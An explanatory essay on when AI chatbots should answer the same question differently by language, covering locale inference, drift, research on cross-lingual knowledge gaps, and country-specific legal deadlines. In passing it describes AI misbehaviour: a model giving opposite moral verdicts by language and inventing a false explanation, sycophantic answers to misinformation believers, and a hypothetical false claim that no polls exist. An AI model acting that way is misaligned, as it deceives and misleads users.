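# When an AI should answer the same question differently depending on language

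## What it means for an answer to depend on language

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their makers have trained further to act as assistants. People write to them in dozens of languages, and a model asked the same question in two languages often gives answers that differ in content as well as wording. Some of these differences help the person asking, but others are faults that easily go unnoticed because few people ask the same question in a second language.

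Suppose an engineer from Madrid wants to open a café there. At home, she asks a chatbot four questions in Spanish: which number to call in an emergency, when the Berlin Wall fell, what is wrong with her business plan, and whether it is wrong for parents to read a teenager's private messages. A week later, on a work trip to Chicago, she asks the same four questions in English.

When a user travels from Spain to the United States and switches from Spanish to English, the emergency number an AI gives her should change from 112 to 911. The reason is the trip, not the language. If she had written in English from Madrid, the right answer would still have been 112. The date the Berlin Wall fell should stay 9 November 1989.

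For her business plan, the English reply may be blunter or chattier than the Spanish one, if that is how people give feedback in each language, but the assessment should be the same. If the café will run out of cash in its eighth month, she needs to read that in both replies. The list of licences should also be the same, because the café will be in Madrid wherever she is typing. On the teenager's messages, a model may report that parents in Spain and parents in the United States see the matter differently, if they do. But if the model also gives its own view, and that view is "yes, that is wrong" in Spanish and "no, that is fine" in English, nothing about her or the case explains the difference.

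Four terms help distinguish these cases. The *prompt language* is the language the user writes in. The *locale* is the place whose laws, services and customs apply to the person asking. *Localization* is a difference between answers, like the two emergency numbers, that is justified by the asker's locale, stated wishes or conventions of speech. *Drift* is a difference, like the two verdicts on the parents, that the prompt language causes without such a justification. Chatbots' answers also vary a little between runs in the same language, but this is not drift because the language did not cause it.

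The business plan example also requires distinguishing *manner* (a reply's tone, length and politeness) from *substance* (what it claims, recommends or judges). *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in medicine, between adapting the content of advice and adapting how it is communicated. Manner can vary more freely with language, because conventions of speech belong to languages and the people who use them. A change in substance needs a reason beyond the language itself. Manner can sometimes affect substance, since a warning can be phrased so softly that it no longer works as a warning.

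### How one model comes to speak many languages

Developers normally train one model on all its languages together, rather than building a separate chatbot for each language and joining them. Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and picks up any language that is common in it. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant.

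The amount of training text varies greatly between languages. Developers seldom publish the figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them. They had freely downloadable models each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted how many were in each language, assuming that the mix of languages in a model's unprompted output reflects the mix in its training text. For comparison, they sampled Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

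| Estimated share of text (%) | English | Chinese | Spanish | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

These estimates are rough. For Llama 2, an older model whose developer did publish the shares, the estimated ranking of languages matched the published one well but not perfectly. Still, the web already leans towards English, and the models lean so much further that the gap is too wide to be an artifact of the estimation method.

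The text in each language differs in content as well as quantity. The Spanish part of the collection comes from different newspapers, ministries and people's arguments than the English part, so a model is trained on different facts and opinions in each language, which is one suspected source of political slant. A model also learns about a place through text in the local language. Takase and Honda found that scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing spent on Japanese text, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the total spent on all languages.

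Post-training covers an even narrower range of languages. In this stage, the model learns from example answers, and from human or automatic ratings of its own answers, when to refuse, how firmly to hedge and how much to flatter. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) describe post-training as still predominantly English-centric, and report that adding even one other language usually improves performance, often in English too. They tested mathematics and calls to software tools, so their results are only indirect evidence about manners and judgement. Still, if a model learned caution from English examples, its caution in Swahili depends on how well that training transfers.

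A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found that in small models the early and late layers are more specific to each language, while the middle layers rely largely on features common to all of them. They found the same pattern in a model trained on no English text, so the common features are not simply English ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by now an old model. When the prompt asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the same internal concepts of smallness and oppositeness become active, and the model then gives the answer in the language of the question. Larger models shared more features across languages.

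A fact that a model learns in one language is mostly unavailable in its other languages, or not reliably available. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. In a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in one language helped the model recall it in the other only about 1% as much as seeing it in that other language did. In a larger model, the figure was about 6%. They attribute part of the problem to tokens, the words and fragments of words into which a model divides text. English and Arabic use largely separate tokens, and that alone can be enough to stop a model from sharing knowledge between them. Even two copies of English shared practically no knowledge when each had its own set of tokens. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found that a model could recall some of its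 English knowledge in Persian, but not most of it.

Those models are far smaller than the ones people chat with, and they are meant to isolate pretraining. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared twenty models, including commercial ones as recent as Claude Opus 4.7. They found that reasoning skill in the newer models carries over almost fully from English to other languages, but they found no comparable progress on facts that Wikipedia covers in only one language. One explanation that fits all these findings is that models share concepts and methods across languages, while many particular facts stay tied to the words in which the model learned them. A model has a *knowledge gap* when it can state a fact in one language but fails to in another. Bajpai and colleagues add that such gaps matter less once a chatbot can search the web, which is fair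 for a football result but less so for things nobody thinks to look up.

### Language, locale, culture and the person

The engineer's two sets of questions differed in both prompt language and locale, which is how the two get confused. Culture and personal identity are often confused with them too. *Culture*, as *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, covers the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a particular group of people. *Personal identity* covers the facts about one person, such as nationality, religion, politics, trade and history. Only the prompt language is always present in the text. Bui and colleagues say this is why research so often uses it as a proxy for everything else, since the healthcare system, the local guidelines and the beliefs of the person asking are frequently missing from the question.

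Language is a poor proxy for a person's circumstances. A medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca, or a patient in Buenos Aires. They share most of a language but live with different clinical norms, resources and ideas about illness. Referral to a specialist clinic may be sound advice in Madrid but useless in a village in southern Mexico. Their roles also differ, regardless of country. A physician in either Madrid or Buenos Aires could use a dosage table that would only frighten the patient.

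A man from Aleppo who has lived in Berlin for nine years asks, in Arabic, how much notice he must give before moving out of his flat. The answer depends on German tenancy law, and it would be the same if a neighbour asked in Vietnamese or German. Explaining Syrian rules instead would be drift, even though it might seem attentive to his culture. His use of Arabic also doesn't show whether he is Muslim, Christian or neither, whether he holds a German passport, or what he thinks of the government in Damascus. If he next asks how to word a letter of condolence to an aunt in Aleppo, Syrian custom does matter, even though he is still in Berlin, because the relevant place depends on the question as well as the person.

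*Localized Cultural Knowledge* uses "cultural localization" differently, to mean fitting an answer to the culture that the input language implies, so that a cultural question in Bengali gets an answer faithful to Bengali culture rather than American culture. The paper calls language a noisy proxy, and Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, India and east London, under three governments. The aim is reasonable when the alternative is to treat every user as an American, but the definition is too broad because it would count any answer that follows the language as a success, including the one about Syrian tenancy law. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that the language of a query does change the cultural context on which a model draws. Language is some evidence of where a person lives (stronger for Icelandic than for Spanish), so a guess based on it will sometimes be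 right, but a statement such as "I live in Berlin" should override that guess.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

*Cross-lingual consistency* means giving answers with the same content to equivalent questions in different languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) uses the term in much the same sense. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) base the expectation of consistency on the logician Gottlob Frege's view that the knowledge a sentence conveys depends on what its expressions refer to. "Paris" refers to the same city in Latin, Arabic or Tamil script, so a model that can complete "Paris is the capital of" in one of them should give the same country in the others.

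"The emergency number" refers to one number in Madrid and another in Chicago, so Frege's argument allows the engineer to get different answers in the two cities. But it still requires the same answer in Spanish and in English for someone in Madrid.

An answer can be the same in every language and still be false. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 factual questions in Spanish and in English, and each gets 60 right in each language. The first model gets the same 60 right in both languages and makes the same mistake on each of the other 40, so its accuracy is 60% and its consistency is 100%. The second gets 20 right in both languages, 40 right only in Spanish and 40 right only in English. Its accuracy is also 60% in each language, but its Spanish and English answers agree on only 20 questions. Comparing accuracy scores would show no difference between the models or between the languages.

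If a model correctly answers a share *a* of the questions in one language and a share *b* of the same questions in another, it must be right in both languages on a share of at least *a* + *b* − 1. This guaranteed overlap is only 20% when the model is 60% accurate in each language, but 90% when it is 95% accurate in each. Very accurate models are therefore consistent on questions that have a right answer, even if nobody aimed for consistency. Questions about the business plan or the teenager's messages may have no answer key, and consistency may then be all an outsider can check.

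The inconsistent model has one advantage for someone who speaks both languages. When its two answers conflict on a plain matter of fact, at least one is wrong, so the person has a reason to look further. The consistent model makes the same 40 mistakes in Spanish and English, so asking in both languages only makes those mistakes more convincing.

Low accuracy and low consistency also call for different fixes. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions in 61 languages, measures consistency as the share of questions on which a model picks the same option in two languages, whether or not that option is right. Han, Zhang and colleagues interpret low accuracy as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, and low consistency as a sign that what it has learned is not shared between languages. If they are right, when a model makes the same mistake in several languages, a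 correction made in one is more likely to carry over to the others. Training for accuracy doesn't automatically improve consistency, or the reverse. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving factual recall across languages, and the method that most improved accuracy on familiar kinds of question was not the one that most improved consistency.

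## When two questions are the same, and what a language reveals about the asker

A student in Madrid asks a chatbot "¿Cuál es la edad mínima para beber?" and a student in Chicago asks it "What is the drinking age?" The questions are good translations of each other, but the first student wants to know about Spain, where the answer is 18, and the second about the United States, where it is 21. Giving both the same number would misinform one of them. Cross-lingual consistency applies to equivalent questions, and a faithful translation of a question may not be equivalent to it.

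### The same sentence can ask different things

The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished two kinds of meaning in *Demonstratives* (1989). *Character* is the meaning a language's conventions give a sentence. *Content* is what someone says by using the sentence on a particular occasion. Suppose Kaplan says "I was insulted yesterday", and a colleague says the same words the next day. The character is the same, but the contents differ because the colleague is talking about another person and another day. Formally, character is a function that takes a context (a speaker, a time, a place) and returns a content. The content of a statement is a function that takes a possible state of the world and returns true or false.

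A translation usually keeps the character of a sentence, but keeping the content can require different words. Kaplan cites Frege's observation that someone who expresses a thought using "today" has to say "yesterday" to express the same thought a day later. Similarly, if the student from Madrid flies to Chicago and wants to ask her old question again, she has to add "in Spain".

Her original question had no word for the place, not even "here". Kaplan noticed the same thing about "It is raining", which seems to leave the location open until someone adds "here". Philosophers disagree about how to account for the missing place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, some think such sentences contain an unpronounced word for it. Others think that speakers communicate more than their words express, or that the content stays the same while its truth varies from place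 to place. On any of these views, the student in Madrid needs the Spanish figure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* separates a question from the sentence that expresses it, which helps in deciding when two questions are the same. One tradition identifies a question with the set of its possible answers, but it is hard to say what counts as an answer, since "I don't know" is a good reply to "Who is coming for dinner?" A more recent approach counts a reply as an answer only if it resolves the issue that the question raised. We can then define two questions as the same if any reply that settles one also settles the other. "It is 21 in the United States" settles the question from Chicago but not the one from Madrid, so the students asked different questions.

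Questions also contain assumptions. "What is the drinking age?" implies that there is exactly one. In Germany, people can buy beer and wine at 16 but spirits only at 18, so a good reply to someone there corrects the assumption instead of picking one number. Two answers can therefore legitimately differ in form as well as in the number they give.

"Do I need to tip?" doesn't specify where the restaurant is or what kind of need the person means. "Need", like "may" and "can", sometimes concerns the law, sometimes morality and sometimes a person's plans. No law requires a diner in New York to tip, but custom does, and waiters depend on the money, so a bare "no" would mislead. Diners in Tokyo don't normally tip. An American in Tokyo should therefore get a "no" in English, and a Japanese visitor to New York should get a "yes" in Japanese. A translator could also accidentally change the question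 by choosing a verb that suggests a legal duty.

The question "When did the war end?" doesn't specify which war. In Spain, *la guerra* often means the Civil War, which ended in 1939, while an English speaker more often means the Second World War, which ended in 1945. Both dates can be right because the two people are asking about different wars. But if a woman in Madrid has been telling the chatbot, in English, about a grandfather who fought for the Spanish Republic, the answer is still 1939. In any language, the reply should name the war so the user can spot a wrong guess.

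"Who is the greatest writer?" is harder, because the answer depends on a standard of greatness as well as on which writers are being considered. Some philosophers hold that a word like "tasty" means something different for each speaker. Others hold that its meaning stays the same, but that the truth of a claim using it depends on whose taste is at issue. On either view, the standard belongs to a person or a community, and people who share a language can have very different standards. A teenager revising for an exam on Spanish literature is choosing from a shorter list than someone who is idly curious, which is a good reason to give them different answers. If neither the question nor the conversation suggests a standard or a list, the language alone is a poor reason to name a different writer.

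Sometimes no exact translation exists. The usual Japanese word for "pumpkin", *kabocha*, normally brings to mind a squash with green skin, so the two words don't mean quite the same thing. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". They present this as a failure to adapt to Japanese culture, but the model may instead have translated the question into an English one and answered that.

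The same thing can happen within a single language. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) give the example "What color is a football?" in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*. The American spelling "color" suggests a brown ball, while "colour" suggests a black and white one. The word "football" is ambiguous, whereas "the drinking age" has a clear meaning but doesn't specify a place. They point out that a model can avoid guessing by describing both balls.

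### A test for justified differences

These cases suggest a test. *Two answers may differ in substance only if the difference comes from what the two people asked, which facts apply to them, or what they want.* Any other difference in substance that comes with the prompt language is drift, though conventions of speech can still justify a difference in manner.

The students get different drinking ages because they asked different questions. If both had written "the drinking age where I live", the answers would differ because they live in different places, and that would be just as acceptable. Answers can also reasonably differ because people want different things. Two neighbors can get different answers about the greatest writer if one asks for a quick recommendation and the other asks for a survey of the arguments.

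One way to apply the test is to translate each answer and show it to the other person, along with the reason for the difference. The student in Chicago can agree that "18, because you are in Spain" is the right answer for someone in Madrid, even though it doesn't help her. The engineer from Madrid got opposite verdicts on whether parents were right to read a teenager's messages, and the only honest reason for the difference is "because you wrote in English this time". Few people would accept that as a reason why the parents' conduct was right or wrong.

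This check can fail because a model can produce a plausible but false reason. Its explanation for the two verdicts might be that Spanish families care more about privacy, although the same woman asked about the same case both times. To catch this, an auditor can change the language while keeping the place fixed, then do the reverse. If the verdict changes when only the language changes, the explanation about Spanish families is false.

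People can also object to an answer for irrelevant reasons. The student in Chicago might think that 18 is too young to drink, but it only matters whether she can see that the answer is correct for someone in Madrid.

### Guessing the place from the language

The test says what a good answer depends on, but a chatbot often doesn't know where the person is. The language of the prompt is some evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives its strength:

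P(place | language) = P(language | place) × P(place) ÷ P(language)

The left side is the probability that someone is in a place, given the language they wrote in. On the right, P(language | place) is the share of people there who would write in that language, P(place) is the probability that the person is there before we see the message, and P(language) is the overall share of messages in that language.

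Suppose someone asks in Japanese, "What number do I call for an ambulance?" and gives no other clue to where they are. Nearly all native speakers of Japanese live in Japan, so we can assume a 98% chance that this person is there. Japan's ambulance number is 119 (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, *How to call an ambulance*), so that answer would be right 98% of the time.

Suppose the same message arrives in Spanish. If every native speaker is equally likely to send it, the probability that it came from a given country is that country's share of the world's native speakers. The table uses population and speaker figures from the Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025), which counts 519 million native speakers worldwide, though the speaker figure for the United States comes from a University of Marburg table based on the institute's data for the previous year.

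| Country | Population (millions) | Native Spanish speakers (% of population) | Native Spanish speakers (millions) | Probability given Spanish (%) | Number to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 138.1 | 94.2 | 130.0 | 25.0 | 911 |
| Colombia | 53.1 | 98.1 | 52.1 | 10.0 | 123 |
| Spain | 49.3 | 95.9 | 47.3 | 9.1 | 112 |
| Argentina | 47.5 | 98.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 107 |
| United States | about 340 | about 13 | 45.0 | 8.7 | 911 |

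The United States shows why both parts of the formula matter. Only about one in eight people there are native Spanish speakers, compared with nineteen in twenty in Spain. But the United States has about seven times as many people, so a message in Spanish is almost as likely to come from there as from Spain. Spain accounts for only one in eleven messages in Spanish, even though it is the country that a phrase like "Spanish user" brings to mind.

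The best single guess is 911, the emergency number in Mexico and the United States, where about 34% of Spanish speakers live. Several smaller countries use it too, which raises the share, but not enough to make the guess safe. These shares are only a starting point, because people in richer countries may use chatbots more, and many Spanish speakers in the United States would ask in English.

Word choice within a language can reveal more about where a person is than the choice of language does. People in Spain call a mobile phone a *móvil*, while most Latin Americans say *celular*. Suppose the person adds that the battery of their *móvil* is running out. If 90% of writers in Spain would use that word, against 2% of writers elsewhere, the probability that the person is in Spain rises from 9% to about 82%.

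### Guessing, asking back or answering for several places

How a chatbot should use these probabilities depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose dialling a wrong number does 100 units of harm, an extra round of question and answer does 10, and reading through a short list does 2. These figures are invented, but the same comparison works with any others. If the best guess has probability *p* of being right, giving only that guess has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × 100, while asking "Where are you?" always does 10 units of harm. Guessing is therefore better only when *p* is above 90%.

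A chatbot can also name the country where the number works. Someone in São Paulo who reads "In Japan, call 119" can see that the answer is for somewhere else and ask again, for a loss of 10 instead of 100. A list of the five countries in the table covers 62% of native Spanish speakers, and the other 38% can see that their country is missing and ask again.

| Reply | Expected cost, asked in Japanese | Expected cost, asked in Spanish |
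|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no country named | 2 | 66 |
| Ask where the person is | 10 | 10 |
| Best guess, with its country or countries named | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Short list of countries and numbers | about 2 | 5.8 |

In Japanese, the best reply is a single number with the country named. In Spanish, a short list is slightly better, and it can end by asking where the person is. Naming the country makes more difference than anything else in the table, because it lets the person see when the chatbot has guessed wrong. This assumes that someone in an emergency reads the label. If they are likely to dial the first number they see, the list becomes much more dangerous and asking first looks better. If the person has let the app use their phone's location, the chatbot doesn't need to guess.

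A wrong answer to a question about tipping might do 5 units of harm, less than the trouble of a follow-up question. Guessing is then better than asking, even when the guess is uncertain, although it still makes sense to say which country the answer is for.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, propose a related formula for how a model should answer when it is unsure of someone's background. The probability of each answer is the sum, over all the possible backgrounds, of the probability of that answer for that background multiplied by the probability of the background:

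P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, background) × P

This is a sensible way to combine the possibilities, but it doesn't settle what to reply. If a chatbot picked an ambulance number at random according to these probabilities, it would give a Spanish speaker the right one only about one time in seven, while always answering 911 would be right one time in three. Neither is good enough when the chatbot could give a short list of numbers instead. The formula also leaves out the harm a wrong answer does, which is the deciding factor in the ambulance case.

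### How well models use the clues

Models often make poor use of language as a clue to where the asker lives. Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on questions with one American answer and one local answer, such as which of two names is more common "here". Their *implicit* prompts were in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and gave no other sign of where the person lived. Their *explicit* prompts were in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models usually chose the local answer more often when the prompt named the country. The gap was above 10 percentage points in most cases and reached 68 points for one model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 22 in the larger, and 37 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 20 in the larger.

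So the models had the local knowledge but did not use it when the language was the only cue. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, the gap shrank greatly.

Their measure has two weaknesses, though. The explicit prompts were in English and the implicit ones were not, so a model that is worse at Bengali would show a gap even if it used every available clue. The scoring also rewards guessing where caution may be better. Without a stated country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. Someone who asks in French which city is likely to be "here" could be in Lyon, Dakar or Montreal, so declining to guess is reasonable, although asking where they are would be more helpful. The models also did worse on American questions in English when the prompt didn't mention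 the United States, as one would expect from Bayes' rule, since people use English all over the world.

Stating the country also had a drawback. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts, with and without a stated country. When the country was stated, the stories were more alike, and another language model rated them more stereotypical. The researchers avoided much of this by *steering*, which means changing the model's internal activity directly as it writes. They recorded how that activity differed with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", then added the difference when the sentence was absent. In the smaller Gemma 2, steering raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 80%. Stating the country raised it to 100%, but the steered stories were more varied and less stereotyped.

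Miao and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4. They wrote nearly 5,000 conversations containing hints about the person's country, such as the name of a shop or the format of a phone number. Each ended with a question about a picture, and the right unit depended on the country, so a temperature might be 40 °C for someone in France and 104 °F for someone in the United States. Models named the right country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two, but they chose the right unit much less often. When instructed to work out the person's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as reliably as they named the country, or more so.

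These models could identify the country and the units people use there, but often failed to connect the two. Without hints, the larger Qwen3-VL model guessed that the person was American 94% of the time, yet the models' answers were mostly in metric units. A model can therefore make a strong assumption about the person that its answer doesn't reflect, so asking a chatbot where it thinks someone lives is a poor way to find out what its answers are based on.

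In the clearest hint that Miao and colleagues used, the person says "I am from" a country. This tells the AI where the person is from, which may not be the relevant place. Someone from France who has moved to Chicago probably has an oven marked in Fahrenheit, so an answer in Celsius wouldn't match it. "I live in", the wording that Veselovsky and colleagues used, is a better guide for most practical questions.

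### Guessing culture, religion and opinions

If language is evidence of where someone is, it is also evidence of their culture, their religion and perhaps their politics. The case for using this evidence is that no default is neutral. A model that makes no assumptions about a person writing in Bengali may in practice treat them as an American. People also don't want to describe their background before asking what to cook for guests. Jin and colleagues count the football example as a benefit to the user, who gets the answer they wanted without explaining where they are from.

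Critics reply that this is stereotyping. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) argues that inferring people's backgrounds from their prompts reduces them to "feature vectors", lists of measured traits, and worsens existing biases. It cites research in which models' answers relied on stereotypes about race, disability, income, gender and age. Miao and colleagues, who favour adapting to users in some cases, also warn that too much adaptation can reinforce echo chambers and fail people who belong to more than one culture. They chose to study units of measurement partly because these are standard within a country and so relatively safe to personalise.

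Guessing a person's religion from their language may be harder to defend than guessing which ambulance number they need. Both guesses follow the odds, but the mistakes about religion fall on the same people every time. Suppose 90% of the people who write in a certain language share a religion, and a chatbot assumes that all of them do. It is right nine times out of ten on average, but it is wrong in every conversation with someone in the other 10%. A Christian from Aleppo who writes in Arabic would keep being taken for a Muslim.

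When a chatbot guesses where someone is, the main danger is that it guesses wrong. If it were certain they were in Mexico, it should give them the Mexican ambulance number. But even a correct guess about someone's opinions is usually no reason to give them a different answer. If the chatbot were certain that someone supported their government, that would be no reason to change its account of what the government had done. Their opinion doesn't change the facts, and it doesn't change the question unless they asked for a sympathetic version. A slanted answer is also much harder to spot than a wrong country, because the person never sees the answer someone else would have got.

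Jin and colleagues suggest judging each use of a user's inferred background by its benefits and harms, whether it breaks privacy or discrimination law, and whether users know about it and agree to it. Guessing the user's country and naming it in the answer does well on all of these criteria. Giving people worse explanations because their writing suggests a poor background clearly fails, and they call it unethical. Their mixed case is a model that tells believers in misinformation what they want to hear, which pleases those users at the time but harms everyone else.

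Religion, like culture, can still be relevant to a question. Someone who asks in Arabic when to take a medicine may be planning to fast during Ramadan, which could affect the timing of the doses. The chatbot can write, "If you are fasting, ask your doctor or pharmacist how to time the doses", without deciding whether they are Muslim. Someone who isn't fasting needs only a second or two to read it. The same sentence would also help a Muslim who asks in English, whom a guess based on language would miss. An "if" sentence lets readers see whether the advice applies to them, as naming the country does for an ambulance number, and is usually better than a guess.

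### When the person has said

Bayes' rule shows why a stated location should override a guess based on language. Take the man from Aleppo who lives in Berlin and writes to a chatbot in Arabic. If one in every 1,000 people who write to it in Arabic lives in Berlin, the odds are 999 to 1 against his living there. He then adds "I live in Berlin". If people in Berlin are 100,000 times as likely to write this as people elsewhere, the odds become about 100 to 1 in favour.

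Probability is only part of the reason. A woman in Cairo who is thinking of moving might write "assume I live in Berlin" before asking about tenancy law. The chatbot has good reason to think she is in Egypt, but it should still answer for Berlin because that is what she asked about. People are entitled to decide what their question is, and her statement completes her question just as adding "in Spain" completed the student's.

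The same holds for a stated identity. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, describe it as a failure to follow instructions when the prompt language overrides what a model knows about the user. For example, a British user might get Shakespeare when asking in English and Cervantes when asking the same question in Spanish. They add that consistency alone would not fix this, since a model could ignore a Mexican user's stated background and give an American answer in every language. Their argument covers only cases where the identity is explicit. They think adapting to the language is often appropriate when someone asks a question that depends on place and gives no background.

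A user's statement should override a guess based on their language only on the point it covers. "I'm Mexican" is good evidence of someone's nationality but doesn't show where they are, what they believe or whether they want Mexican examples in a story. If a tourist writes in Spanish, "I'm Mexican and I'm on holiday in Tokyo. How do I call an ambulance?", she needs the Japanese number, 119. A good reply would give her that number in Spanish and, because of her language, add that the Tokyo Metropolitan Government offers Spanish interpretation on emergency calls.

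## Law, public services and medical guidance that differ by place

A woman receives a dismissal letter and asks a chatbot in German how long she has to challenge it in court. The answer depends on whether she works in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

In Germany, she has until 23 March to sue. The Dismissal Protection Act, published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), gives employees three weeks from the day they receive written notice. In Austria, the deadline also depends on whether her firm has a works council, an elected body that represents the staff. If the firm should have one but doesn't, she has two weeks, until 16 March, according to JUSLINE's *§ 107 ArbVG Anfechtung durch den Arbeitnehmer*. If the firm has a council that objected to the dismissal, she can ask it to sue. The council then has one week, and if it does nothing, she has two more weeks to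 sue herself, according to another paragraph on JUSLINE.

Under the Swiss Code of Obligations (droit-bilingue.ch, *Obligationenrecht*), she must object in writing before her notice period ends and then sue within 180 days of the end of the job. She would usually be suing only for money, because even a wrongful dismissal ends the contract, as the law firm Bär & Karrer (2025) explains.

Some of these mix-ups do more harm than others. If a chatbot gives a worker in Vienna the German deadline for going to court, she may file a week late and lose her case. Giving a worker in Munich the Austrian deadline would only make her hurry unnecessarily.

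A colleague in Munich who gets the same letter and asks in Turkish also has until 23 March. The Bavarian labour courts (Arbeitsgerichte Bayern) give the three-week deadline in a Turkish-language leaflet, and Justizportal Niedersachsen's *Merkblatt Kündigungsschutzklage* gives it in Arabic for the courts of Lower Saxony. In Turkey, he would have a month to apply to a mediator. If a chatbot gave him the Turkish deadline and he waited until the last day, he would miss the German one by ten days.

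The reply in Turkish may still need a warning that the reply in German can leave out. For example, a Russian-language leaflet from Justizportal Niedersachsen warns that the courts accept claims only in German and will not translate them. The rule applies to everyone, but someone who writes in Turkish is more likely to need the warning. The prompt language is therefore a reason to add it, but the deadline should be the same in both replies.

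According to *Kündigung in Deutschland*, Infobest's guide for cross-border commuters, the court responsible is normally the one for the place of work. Someone who lives in Strasbourg and works in Germany therefore needs the German deadline for challenging a dismissal, even if she asks in French. An AI should ask such users where they work rather than where they live.

### Which country's rules chatbots assume

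People who test models on law often state the country in the prompt, a detail that ordinary users often leave out. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, has the model assume that only German law applies. A prompt in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) has the model presume Swiss law.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules chatbots use when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts about law and public services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and gave each one in English and in Chinese to four American models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese ones, including DeepSeek. Each model answered with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give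 only one answer. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one used.

| Share of answers (%) | US rules, asked in English | Chinese rules, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American models, no added instruction | 29.2 | 42.9 |
| Chinese models, no added instruction | 16.1 | 61.7 |
| American models, only one answer allowed | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| Chinese models, only one answer allowed | 81.1 | 46.1 |

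The prompt language mattered much more than where the developer was based. Across all three conditions, the American models used US rules in 43% of their English answers and in fewer than 1% of their Chinese ones. Without an added instruction, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general, which is reasonable when the user hasn't named a country. When instructed to give only one answer, the models did this much less often. A company that tells its chatbot to be brief and decisive could accidentally cause the same change.

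The experiment doesn't fully separate language from other clues about where the user is. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and at least one named a specific procedure in mainland law. These clues made it safer to assume China for the Chinese prompts than it would be to assume the United States for someone writing in English. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people who write to those chatbots in Chinese are more likely than most Chinese speakers to live elsewhere, such as in Melbourne or California. Wang and Suresh also warn that providers may add hidden instructions and that people don't usually ask for help in short phrases.

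An AI can also assume the wrong country when several countries share a language. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI advice that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

They suggest the same remedies that suited the ambulance question, which are to ask where the person is or to name the country. Similarly, in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models help people find information, an answer that presents American institutions or laws as universal gets 0 if the country is unknown, but one that labels them as American can get 1. Wang and Suresh add that too many questions burden newcomers, who may not know the official terms. A chatbot could give the dismissed woman the most urgent possibility first: "If you work in Austria, you may have only two weeks. Where do you work?"

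### Laws that forbid an answer or require a false one

Three weeks is the correct answer in Germany because German law makes it so. Other laws restrict what people may publish without changing the facts. Italy, for example, bans publishing opinion polls in the last 15 days before an election.

Suppose Italy's pre-election ban on publishing new polls covers chatbots, and someone in Rome asks who is ahead a week before the vote. A chatbot can answer honestly by saying that Italian law forbids it to share new polls and offering the last ones published before the ban. It would be dishonest to claim that no new polls exist, or to present the old ones as the latest. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises to tell users when the law requires it to omit something.

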